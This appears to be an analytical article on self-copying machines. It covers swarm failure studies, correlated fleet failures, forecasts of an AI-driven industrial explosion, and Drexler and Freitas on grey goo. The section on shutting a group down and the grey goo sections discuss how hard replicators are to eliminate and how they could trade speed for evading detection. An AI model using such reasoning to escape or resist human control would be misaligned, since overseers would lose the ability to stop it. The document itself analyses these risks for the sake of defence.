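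These numbers are based on the assumptions that the machines fail independently, have ample parts and energy, and don't hide or defend themselves, that nobody hunts them, and that each new machine starts copying at once. Freitas and Merkle show that after 20 copying cycles, one machine becomes about a million if its copies start copying immediately, but only about ten thousand if each copy first needs a cycle to mature.

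Shortages are fairly easy to add to the model. Bansaye and Méléard describe a version in which competition raises every individual's death rate as numbers grow, so the population levels off. The assumption that robots fail independently is harder to relax, and experiments with robot swarms give good reason to doubt it.

### Half-broken robots

A swarm is a group of fairly simple robots that coordinate without a leader, each reacting to its neighbours. Researchers often assume that such groups cope well with failures. For example, in *Recent Developments in Self-Assembling Multi-Robot Systems*, Bray and Groß (2023) describe self-assembling robot systems as robust to losing some modules, but note that researchers have tested only a small portion of the control algorithms on real robots.

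Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined how faults in a few robots affect a swarm that stays together by radio, moves towards a beacon and surrounds it. They considered the effect of six kinds of fault on five swarm behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. A completely dead robot did the least harm because the others drove around it. The serious cases all involved a robot that could no longer move but might still be in radio contact. Its neighbours kept trying to stay close to it, so it acted as an anchor.

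Winfield and Nembrini turned this into a rough formula for a swarm of N robots:

reliability = (1 − p1)^N − p6^N

Here p1 is the chance that a robot becomes an anchor and p6 the chance that it dies completely. Adding robots makes it less likely that all of them die, but more likely that at least one becomes an anchor. With p1 = 0.001 and p6 = 0.1, the best size is only three or four robots, and the formula gives a swarm of 1,000 a reliability of 37%. They attached a "clear health warning" to this result. The formula is harsh because it counts a single anchor as the failure of the whole swarm. They still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust.

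Bjerknes and Winfield later studied the problem with ten real e-pucks, small wheeled robots that kept together by sensing each other's infrared signals. They disabled one or two robots and timed how long the others took to get away from the disabled ones while heading for a beacon. They ran each case ten times.

| Disabled robots | Average time to leave them behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 seconds |
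| One dead | 387 seconds |
| Two dead | 453 seconds |
| One with failed motors but working signals | 879 seconds |
| Two with failed motors but working signals | 1,279 seconds |

With two half-broken robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones. Bjerknes and Winfield call the swarm's escape "swarm self-repair", though the swarm can travel again because it abandons the broken robots, not because it repairs them.

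They then estimated what would happen in larger swarms. A bigger swarm is wider and also moves more slowly, so the time it needs to escape grows in proportion to the number of robots. More robots also means more failures per hour. The number of new failures during an escape therefore grows roughly with the square of the swarm's size, while the number the swarm can tolerate, which they put at 10% of its robots, grows only in proportion to its size. Their figures, with eight hours between failures for each robot, work out as follows:

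| Robots | Time to escape one half-broken robot | Average new failures in that time | Failures tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 |
| 80 | 117 minutes | 17 | 8 |

A swarm of 40 robots has only about an even chance of succeeding. Increasing the time between failures from eight hours to 24 raises the size of the largest swarm with 90% reliability from 20 robots to 70. The estimate is pessimistic because it treats every failure as the anchoring kind, and the 10% limit comes from trials with only ten robots.

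The result also depends on the kind of work. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish team work, which needs several robots to interact, from parallel work, which any robot could do alone. *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) simulated a parallel task in which robots spread out to cover an area and failed robots stopped contributing. At low failure rates, groups of 1,000 kept outperforming a single robot that never failed, while small groups eventually fell behind it.

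A self-copying factory like the one NASA designed would be closer to team work, because it could not finish a copy if its only chemical plant stopped, even if its mining robots kept digging. A population of separate machines, each able to copy itself, would be closer to parallel work and so to the birth-and-death model. But the machines could still get in each other's way. In O'Keeffe's simulations of robots fetching objects, robots that had shut down sometimes blocked a corridor completely.

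O'Keeffe's remedy was to send worn robots back to a base for servicing before they failed. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as shutting robots down after they failed. Fault detection made an even bigger difference in *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), which simulated 200 robots holding a formation while each had a 10% chance of a brief fault every second. Nearly all the robots held their places with countermeasures, whereas without them every robot was too far out of position within 25 seconds.

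### One flaw in every copy

Winfield and Nembrini described swarms as having no common point of failure, but they studied random faults in individual robots and set design errors aside. Identical robots share a design, so a flaw in it can affect all of them at once. Copying a robot would also copy the flaw, and a replacement module built to the same plan would contain it too.

Such a flaw might also be hard to notice. O'Keeffe's fault detector compares each robot with its neighbours and is less likely to flag behaviour that other robots share, so it would probably miss a fault that developed in every robot at the same rate.

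Driverless taxis show how this can happen outside the laboratory. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A larger fleet gave no protection because the additional cars had the same flaw.

Machines without a shared flaw can still fail together if they depend on the same service. On 31 March 2026 at least 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, in what police called a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The cars had lost contact with their cloud platform, and a safety rule then made them stop where they were,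 according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) ("A hundred days since Apollo Go broke down in Wuhan"). The rule makes sense for a single car, but so many cars stopping at once blocked main roads.

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the cars had returned to some outer districts after four months. Baidu had still not published the exact cause of the failure. The cars had been out of service because Baidu suspended the service across the whole city, not because hundreds of them broke down separately. The failure also affected other companies, because China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

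Energy is another shared dependence. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how several Waymo cars ran out of battery in a holiday traffic jam in July 2026 and blocked the road themselves. Robots that all used one charging network would stop together if it failed for long enough. A self-copying group that bought its chips from one supplier could keep working after deliveries ended, but it could not make more machines once its stock ran out.

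Having more machines does not protect a group from an event that permanently disables all of them. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the group has a 9.6% chance of being lost within ten years, whether it has ten machines or ten million. An operator could reduce this risk by using several designs, suppliers and energy sources. But different designs make it harder to exchange modules, and a group with more kinds of parts has more to manufacture before it can copy itself.

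### Shutting the group down

A self-copying group could recover from losses without new deliveries, which would make it valuable to an operator but also harder for anyone else to eliminate. In the example with b = 1 and d = 0.5, if a single raid destroyed 99% of a million machines, the group would regrow to its original size in about nine years. To make the group shrink for good, its opponents would have to keep removing machines at a rate above b − d, here 0.5 per machine per year. That means more than 5,000 removals a year from a population of 10,000, and more than 500,000 from a population of a million, so acting early would save a great deal of work.

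Raids could achieve the same if they came often enough. Raids that each destroyed 99% of the group would have to come less than 9.2 years apart, and raids that each destroyed half, less than 1.4 years apart. If shortages had already stopped the group's growth, slower removal would also shrink it, but only to a smaller stable size, because each survivor would have more parts available. Removal at 0.25 per machine per year, for example, would halve the group.

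Even a successful removal campaign could take decades. *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic* (2013) gives a formula for the time until a shrinking population disappears. This time grows only with the logarithm of the starting number. If removal raised the total loss rate to 1.5 while b stayed at 1, eliminating 10,000 machines would take about 17 years on average, and eliminating a million would take about 27. The formula assumes that the last few machines are as easy to find as the first, which seems unlikely if some are underground or on the far side of an asteroid.

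Stopping the copying would be much easier than hunting down the machines if they all depended on something people could withhold, such as imported chips or a signal built into the design for that purpose. Every group of robots that exists today depends on people for its parts. With b at zero, the group in the example would halve every 1.4 years, even if nobody removed any machines. Good repair would slow that decline. If the machines could fix most of their own damage and had a permanent loss rate of only 0.05 a year, half of them would still be working 14 years after the last copy.

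## How fast could robots that build robots multiply?

If AI and robots could do all the work in mines, factories and power stations, industry could probably double in size every one to two years with today's production methods. Industry as a whole already makes all its own parts, so robots would only have to take over the jobs that people do. But today's robots cannot do many of those jobs, and even with better robots, the economy would need several years to reach that growth rate.

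### From coached workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar describe this kind of growth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They call their text a "rough research note" and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. The industrial explosion, as they call it, would have three stages:

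1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems plan production and coach workers in real time, for example through a phone's camera and microphone. Workers might become twice as productive and firms three times, and twice as many people might do manual work once AI has taken over office jobs. Together, these gains give roughly ten times today's physical output.
2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace the human workers, and the factories together make more robots and more factories.
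3. **Nanotechnology.** Tiny machines do the building, because small things are faster to make. Bacteria, for instance, multiply faster than larger organisms.

They expect physical growth to start later than growth in AI's mental abilities and to be slower. Once a company has trained a new AI system, it can immediately run millions of copies, but it would need years to build millions of robots.

### Two routes to a doubling time of about a year

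Davidson and Hadshar used two methods to estimate how quickly robot factories could double at first. In both, they assumed today's machines and plenty of AI to control them.

One way to estimate how fast robot factories could multiply is to compare what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022 the buildings and equipment of US manufacturing were worth about twice the value that manufacturing added that year. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Labour costs and slow construction could lengthen this. But robot factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

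The other way is to work out how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price is only possible if the maker can use existing factories. Doubling the number of robots would require new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. That expense raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one year.

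Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the humanoid calculation. The agreement between the two results is weak evidence in any case, because each comes to a year only after large adjustments based on judgement.

### Why the doublings might get shorter

Products usually become cheaper as their makers gain experience. If robots and other machines cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. How soon this happens depends on how many times output has to double before the cost halves. The Forethought note gives figures from other fields of about three doublings for the economy as a whole, two to ten for energy industries and one to 2.5 for hardware. Computer chips are an exception, at 0.2. For robots, the only figure is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which provided no raw data. Davidson and Hadshar settled on a range of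 one to five.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles each time the cost halves. A thousandfold increase, which is ten doublings, then takes this long:

| Doublings of output needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 10 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

The shorter times assume that costs keep halving everywhere, including in mines and power stations. Research also contributed a good deal to past falls in cost, though AI might do that research too.

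Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate an upper limit on speed. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. From this they suggest that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison is generous because flies and rats eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have made, while a robot economy would have to start from ore.

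### Counting what every industry needs

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed estimate in 2026. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US government data on about 400 industries instead of one ratio for all of manufacturing.

The data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points, as Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry uses.

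From these tables Binder calculated the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. In slightly simplified form, it is the largest g for which some mix of outputs x, with no negative amounts, satisfies

(I − A)x = (g + δ)Kx

The symbols mean the following:

- **x** is the list of what each industry produces in a year, in dollars.
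- **A** is the table of materials. Each entry is the amount of one good that an industry uses up to make a dollar of its own product.
- **I** is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so (I − A)x is what remains of each good after all industries have taken their materials.
- **K** is the table of equipment and buildings. Each entry is the amount of one good that an industry must have installed for each dollar of yearly output.
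- **δ** is the share of equipment that wears out each year. Binder uses different rates for different kinds of equipment.
- **g** is the growth rate per year.

The right-hand side is what industry needs to replace worn-out equipment and expand at rate g. The two sides must balance for every good at once, so the mix of outputs matters. An economy with plenty of steel but few machine tools cannot grow at the maximum rate.

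With only one good, the equation is easy to solve. Suppose equipment worth $1 million makes $0.8 million of new equipment a year, uses up no materials and loses 10% of its value to wear. Each dollar of yearly output needs $1.25 of equipment, so K = 1.25, A = 0 and δ = 0.1:

1 = (g + 0.1) × 1.25

g = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7

The stock of equipment grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.7 a year, so it doubles in ln 2 / 0.7 = 0.99 years. If a quarter of the output went on materials, the growth rate would fall to 0.5 a year and doubling would take 1.4 years.

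### Results with today's methods

In Binder's model, robots and data centres replace every worker, but production methods stay as they were in 2017. Each robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock. The table gives the doubling time in years, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock shifts | Machines never stop |
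|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, since machines still have to cool down and cutting tools wear out. The economy would therefore double in roughly 9 to 14 months if everything were reinvested.

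Delays slow growth substantially at such speeds because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. The table assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. If the average wait for buildings were two years and there were no wait for equipment, the doubling time with round-the-clock shifts would be about 17 months, compared with 10 or 11 with no waiting. A two-year average wait corresponds to roughly four years of construction, because builders add materials gradually and the average beam or pipe sits idle for half the construction period.

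Consumption makes the largest difference in the table, roughly halving the growth rate. Binder also gives a simpler case in which people reinvest half of all output and the economy doubles every 20 months. He thinks competition would push reinvestment higher. If two countries started out equal and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be producing about twice as much as the second after two years.

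In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from today's 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Although robots would run this economy, they would make up only 1.4% of its output, and data centres 0.5%. In Binder's series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips at today's operating hours lowers the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, although his article says that such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

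The fuel matters too. Building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. With round-the-clock shifts and no construction delays, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these growth rates:

| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's extraction costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
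| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar power and batteries at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage. That would not last through the night, so a fully solar economy would probably grow more slowly than the table suggests.

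### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes many consumer goods and services but few autonomous robots, and machine tools are in short supply. Binder therefore modelled the shift to the right mix separately, using 71 broader industries. Electricity generation would double about four years after full automation and again about two years later. Machinery and metal production could double within months because they start from a low level. Electricity generation grows more slowly because it is a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. Every other industry uses electricity, so Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size.

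How quickly electricity doubles depends on how much output people reinvest and how fast they build. If they reinvest half of all output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, electricity doubles in 4.3 years. If they reinvest 30% and the delay is a year, it takes 6.7 years.

An even simpler model starts with no automated industry and lets it grow inside the ordinary economy. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into the automated industry each year, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only about seven years because most of the later growth comes from the automated industry itself. A small country or a single rich company might therefore start such growth if it could obtain the robots and enough energy and materials.

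### Faster methods and the energy limit

A later part of the series drops the assumption that factories keep their 2017 methods. Binder now puts the doubling time at four to eight months, using only technology that exists or existed in the past. Several changes contribute:

- Factories no longer need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Binder is most confident about this one.
- Average plants catch up part of the way with the best ones. A plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more from the same inputs than an average plant, and Binder treats only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants as something AI could close. That is far less than the threefold gain from better-run firms in the Forethought note.
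- Factories use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine built to last 30 years makes little sense if the economy doubles every year, because by the end of its life it would be a negligible part of a billion times as much equipment.
- Industries return to methods that use more labour and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. By Binder's calculation, the growth rate that the US economy could have reached with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because companies kept replacing workers with expensive machines.

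The last two changes are the least certain. Binder had to estimate how flimsy each kind of equipment could become, and many products have changed too much since 1947 for a fair comparison.

Energy limits the growth rate even if nothing else does. The energy payback time is how long a power source takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy that ran on such panels could grow by at most 10% a day, so it would take at least about seven days to double.

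Present technology is much slower than that. Binder calculates that an electricity industry based on today's solar farms would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. That alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, or a doubling every 13 months. He also designed a minimal system of thin panels that last only a year, with storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line. This system would produce enough to replace itself in about ten days. When he includes the factories that make the panels and the time to build them, the shortest doubling time is 16 days.

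This is close to the "days or weeks" that Davidson and Hadshar took from biology. But Binder's figure covers only the power system, and it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet produces on a large scale. Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains, which he says could limit growth more than energy does.

### What could slow it down

Chips may be the hardest part to expand. Some readers of Binder's series expect them to be the main bottleneck, since chip-making is extremely complex and new plants take a long time to set up. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of all equipment to slow growth much, and that companies could make up for long delays by starting more plants. But he admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that his tables might hide a shortage inside a larger industry. This is a real weakness, because a table in dollars assumes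 that more money will always buy more highly specialised chip-making machines. The number of chips needed is also very uncertain. Binder assumes that one server can replace more than a hundred workers, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. His test with tenfold costs covers only part of that range.

Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder argues that this would matter less than it seems, because people freed from other work could do those tasks. If only one task in 20 still needed humans, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. He expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. His argument works well for simple jobs, but less well for jobs such as repairing chip-making equipment, which most displaced workers could not learn quickly.

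The limit is much tighter if machines cannot do physical work at all. A model by Konrad Kording and a co-author, discussed on the podcast Justified Posteriors, divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In the model, output levels off no matter how much AI expands.

Companies could also be slow to adopt the new machines. Binder accepts this but thinks it would delay the explosion by only a few years. He notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Software is a poor guide here, though, because robots have to be built and delivered. Governments might also decide to restrain such growth, even if factories could achieve it.

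The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* presents the objection that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. Binder's figures suggest that metals would be a fairly small problem, since mining is only about 1% of output. He expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings, and even 20 times as much would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. But if oil and gas extraction needed ten times as much equipment, the rate would drop to 0.41.

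The two positions are closer than they look. Thirty times today's output is nearly five doublings away, and Binder's detailed estimates for metals only go up to ten times today's output. At that point copper miners would be digging ore with so little copper in it that ordinary methods might soon fail. He expects industry to have switched largely from oil to other energy sources and from copper to aluminium, which is far more plentiful.

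Demand could also limit growth. According to Binder, giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is little more than three doublings, so ordinary consumption might account for only the first several years of growth. After that, most of the demand would have to come from new kinds of goods, or from companies and governments that wanted more machines to compete with one another. An arms race could provide such demand for a long time. Binder's growth rate is what industry could achieve if people chose to keep reinvesting, which they might not.

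Most economists forecast far less. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI will add about 1% to US output over ten years, and objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that forecasts of much higher growth should be doubted because rich countries find even 3% a year very hard to sustain. Binder replies that they find it hard because they cannot manufacture workers, so they depend on new ideas to grow. Some economists agree with him about the effects of full automation. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research.

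The disagreement is therefore over whether full automation will happen, which no one can determine from input-output tables. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, made the same criticism, writing that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

### Can robots do the work?

Binder and Forethought both assume AI that can control machines at least as well as people control their hands, in every job from digging ore to fitting cables. Binder believes this will follow once AI can do all the work that people do remotely at a computer, because that work already requires spatial reasoning and real-time control. He does not think mechanical hands are the obstacle. Human operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees can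 farm and weld with a simple two-fingered hook. These examples show that crude hands can do skilled work under good control, but not that they can do it fast enough for a factory. Binder himself says that remote control was worth its cost only where a person could not be present.

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to take longer to automate than mental work, because the tasks are more varied and training data are expensive to collect. The shortage of data at Agile Robots in Germany fits that view. AI has made robots more dexterous. In August 2026 Binder cited systems that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, but building a robot takes many other skills.

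Sales provide indirect evidence of what humanoids can do. According to the market research company IDC (2026), more than 85% of the humanoids sold in 2025 went into performances, education, data collection and guided tours, while factories and warehouses were only starting to try them out. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports some progress since then, with 13% of new humanoids going to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics in the first half of 2026.

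That makes about 2,900 humanoids for manufacturing, roughly 1% of the number of ordinary industrial robots that factories install in half a year. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* had earlier forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of new humanoids in 2027. That now looks doubtful, because most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) ("Global humanoid robot shipments pass 16,000 in third quarter").

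### How fast robot numbers are growing

Five million industrial robots were at work worldwide in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate the number doubles about every eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots during the year, but the total rose by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones going out of use. The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth.

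Humanoid shipments are growing much faster, from a far smaller base. Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) ("World shipments of humanoid robots exceed 38,000"). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 in all of 2026, up from 16,000 in 2025, which would mean shipments doubling roughly every seven months.

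Sales are rising steeply by every count, but the exact numbers are uncertain. Fortune (2026) quotes a count of just over 13,000 for 2025 from the research firm Omdia. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide count of 19,100, another of over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Small models, which made up most of UBTech's sales, may explain much of the gap.

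Forecasters expect the pace to slow. IDC predicts shipments of more than 510,000 a year by 2030, about ten times the 2026 figure, or a doubling every 14 months. Binder puts robot production at tens of millions within a few years of full automation. If Counterpoint's projection holds, makers will have shipped about 66,000 humanoids in 2025 and 2026 together. Going from that number to 20 million would take about eight doublings, or more than nine years at one doubling every 14 months.

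The present growth comes from investors' spending on new factories rather than from robots building robots. Tesla and the American company Figure AI plan production lines that use robots, according to Counterpoint Research. For now, though, a thousand more humanoids do almost nothing to speed up production of the next thousand.

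## Could self-copying machines spread out of control?

No self-copying machine built so far could spread out of control, because they all need parts that people supply. The industrial growth Binder describes would not count as runaway replication either, since owners could stop it by not reinvesting. The runaway case researchers have studied most closely involves machines too small to see.

### Drexler's grey goo

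The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that would build things molecule by molecule. He imagined one such machine in a bottle of chemicals, copying itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion. With unlimited chemicals, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but the bottle would run out long before then.

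The danger comes from a self-copying machine that could survive outside a controlled environment. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", which he called the grey goo problem. The machines need not be grey or gooey; the name was meant to suggest that something able to outcompete all living things could still be less interesting than crabgrass.

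Such a machine would need food that is common in nature and provides energy. It would have to carry its whole building plan and the tools to take apart leaves, wood and flesh and rebuild their atoms into a copy of itself. It could not depend on parts or instructions from outside. It would therefore need full closure in a body smaller than most cells, whereas the NASA team's paper design needed about 100 tons of equipment to approach it. According to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Drexler holds that nobody could make such a machine by accident.

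### How fast could the goo eat?

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gave the first detailed estimate of how quickly such machines could consume the living world. Freitas assumed they would be made largely of diamond-like carbon.

Self-copying machines would get little carbon or usable energy from ordinary rock. Carbon makes up about 0.03% of the Earth's crust, compared with 23% of living matter. Rock's natural radioactivity provides less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the machines would need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of their own volume. Plants and animals would supply both carbon and energy. An average square metre of land carries about 10 kg of living matter, which holds roughly ten times the energy that sunlight could deliver there in an eight-hour day.

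Freitas estimated that the simplest machine able to do all this would contain about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to build a copy. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10^15 kg and contains enough carbon for 1.2 × 10^15 kg of machines. If each new part starts work as soon as it is finished, the time to get there from a single machine is

t = τ × ln(M / M0) = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^−18) ≈ 7,600 seconds

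Here τ is the copying time, M0 the mass of one machine and M the final mass. The answer is about two hours, assuming that food is always within reach. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take about a month to cover the globe from one place. Releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced places could cut that to six hours.

Scarce elements might slow self-copying machines more. The designs Freitas examined contain far more sulphur than living things or rocks do, so a machine might need up to 41 times as long to collect enough of it. Different materials could reduce that delay.

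He thought the greatest near-term risk might come from a much simpler machine that consumed only one uniform, energy-rich material. His main example was tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt, since the machines could spread from place to place along roads. The world's road asphalt weighs about 0.6% as much as all living things.

### Heat as a brake and an alarm

Building molecules gives off heat, which Freitas considered a much tighter limit than food or wind. He used Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of product. Billions of tons of machines working at once would warm the planet, and if they worked fast enough, they would boil or burn their own food.

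The Earth loses heat to space faster as it gets warmer, so each temperature allows a certain amount of extra heat and no more. Freitas calculated the shortest possible time for the last doubling, in which the machines go from half the biosphere to all of it:

t = E / (2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 − 1.75 × 10^17)

E is the heat released in that doubling, in joules, and T is the average surface temperature in kelvins. The first term in the brackets is the heat that the Earth radiates each second, and the second is what it receives from the Sun. The model leaves out greenhouse gases, so its Earth starts at 8 °C.

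| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 46 days | 1 hour |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

At 27 °C and 100 megajoules per kilogram, the machines would reach the limit when they had consumed only 0.001% of living matter. From then on they could produce only a fixed mass of copies per day without getting hotter, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

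Anyone releasing such machines would have to choose between speed and concealment. Infrared satellites could detect fast machines as hot spots. Freitas put the threshold for immediate detection through the climate at about 4 °C of warming, and machines that stayed below it would need about 20 months to consume the world's living matter. Slower machines could avoid detection by temperature, but they would need many years, during which people could find them by sampling. Very slow machines might make no progress, because plants would grow back. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year to outpace regrowth.

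The principle is sound and applies to planned growth too. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) uses it to work out how long a planet could stay habitable if its inhabitants' energy use kept growing exponentially.

The figure of 20 months is much less certain. Freitas assumed 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, or 5 × 10^23 joules in the last doubling. By his own estimate, burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10^23 joules. Machines powered only by biomass could not release more heat than the biomass contained. If the last doubling released half of the biosphere's energy, it could finish in about two months with the same 4 °C of warming.

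Peter McCluskey raised a different objection, that the machines could destroy living matter without converting all of it. They might turn a tenth of it into copies and store the rest undigested, which would let the destruction spread about ten times as fast while producing the same heat. He argued that the limit should depend on the least energy needed to disable living things.

Efficiency matters even more, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it, and pointed out that life, after billions of years of evolution, uses about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon it fixes.

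### Machines that live on air and sunlight

Freitas also considered machines that would not eat living things directly. One kind, "gray dust", would float in the air, take its carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. Starting from a single machine, it could block out the Sun in two days, not counting the time needed to spread. Its growth would then level off because the machines would shade one another.

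Heat would provide little warning here. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect the dust once it blocked about 1% of the light, only three and a half hours before complete darkness. Freitas suggested that improved dust monitors might detect it at a hundred-millionth of its final mass, which would give about 14 hours' warning. He proposed removing the dust with tiny flying robots carrying nets, launched in 88 kg loads from a million sites. That defence would require the same technology as the attack, and someone would have to build and position the robots beforehand. His conclusion that early detection would allow an effective response therefore depends on preparations that nobody has made.

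Machines that lived on bare rock would be slower, because they too would need sunlight. Even if they captured 30% of the light falling on all the world's land, they would take about 2.6 years to equal the mass of living things.

### Factories that stay in one place

By 2004 Drexler was arguing that nobody needed to build anything like grey goo. He and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler (2004) summed up its message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that manufacturing with molecules would be simpler and more efficient using systems that do not replicate themselves.

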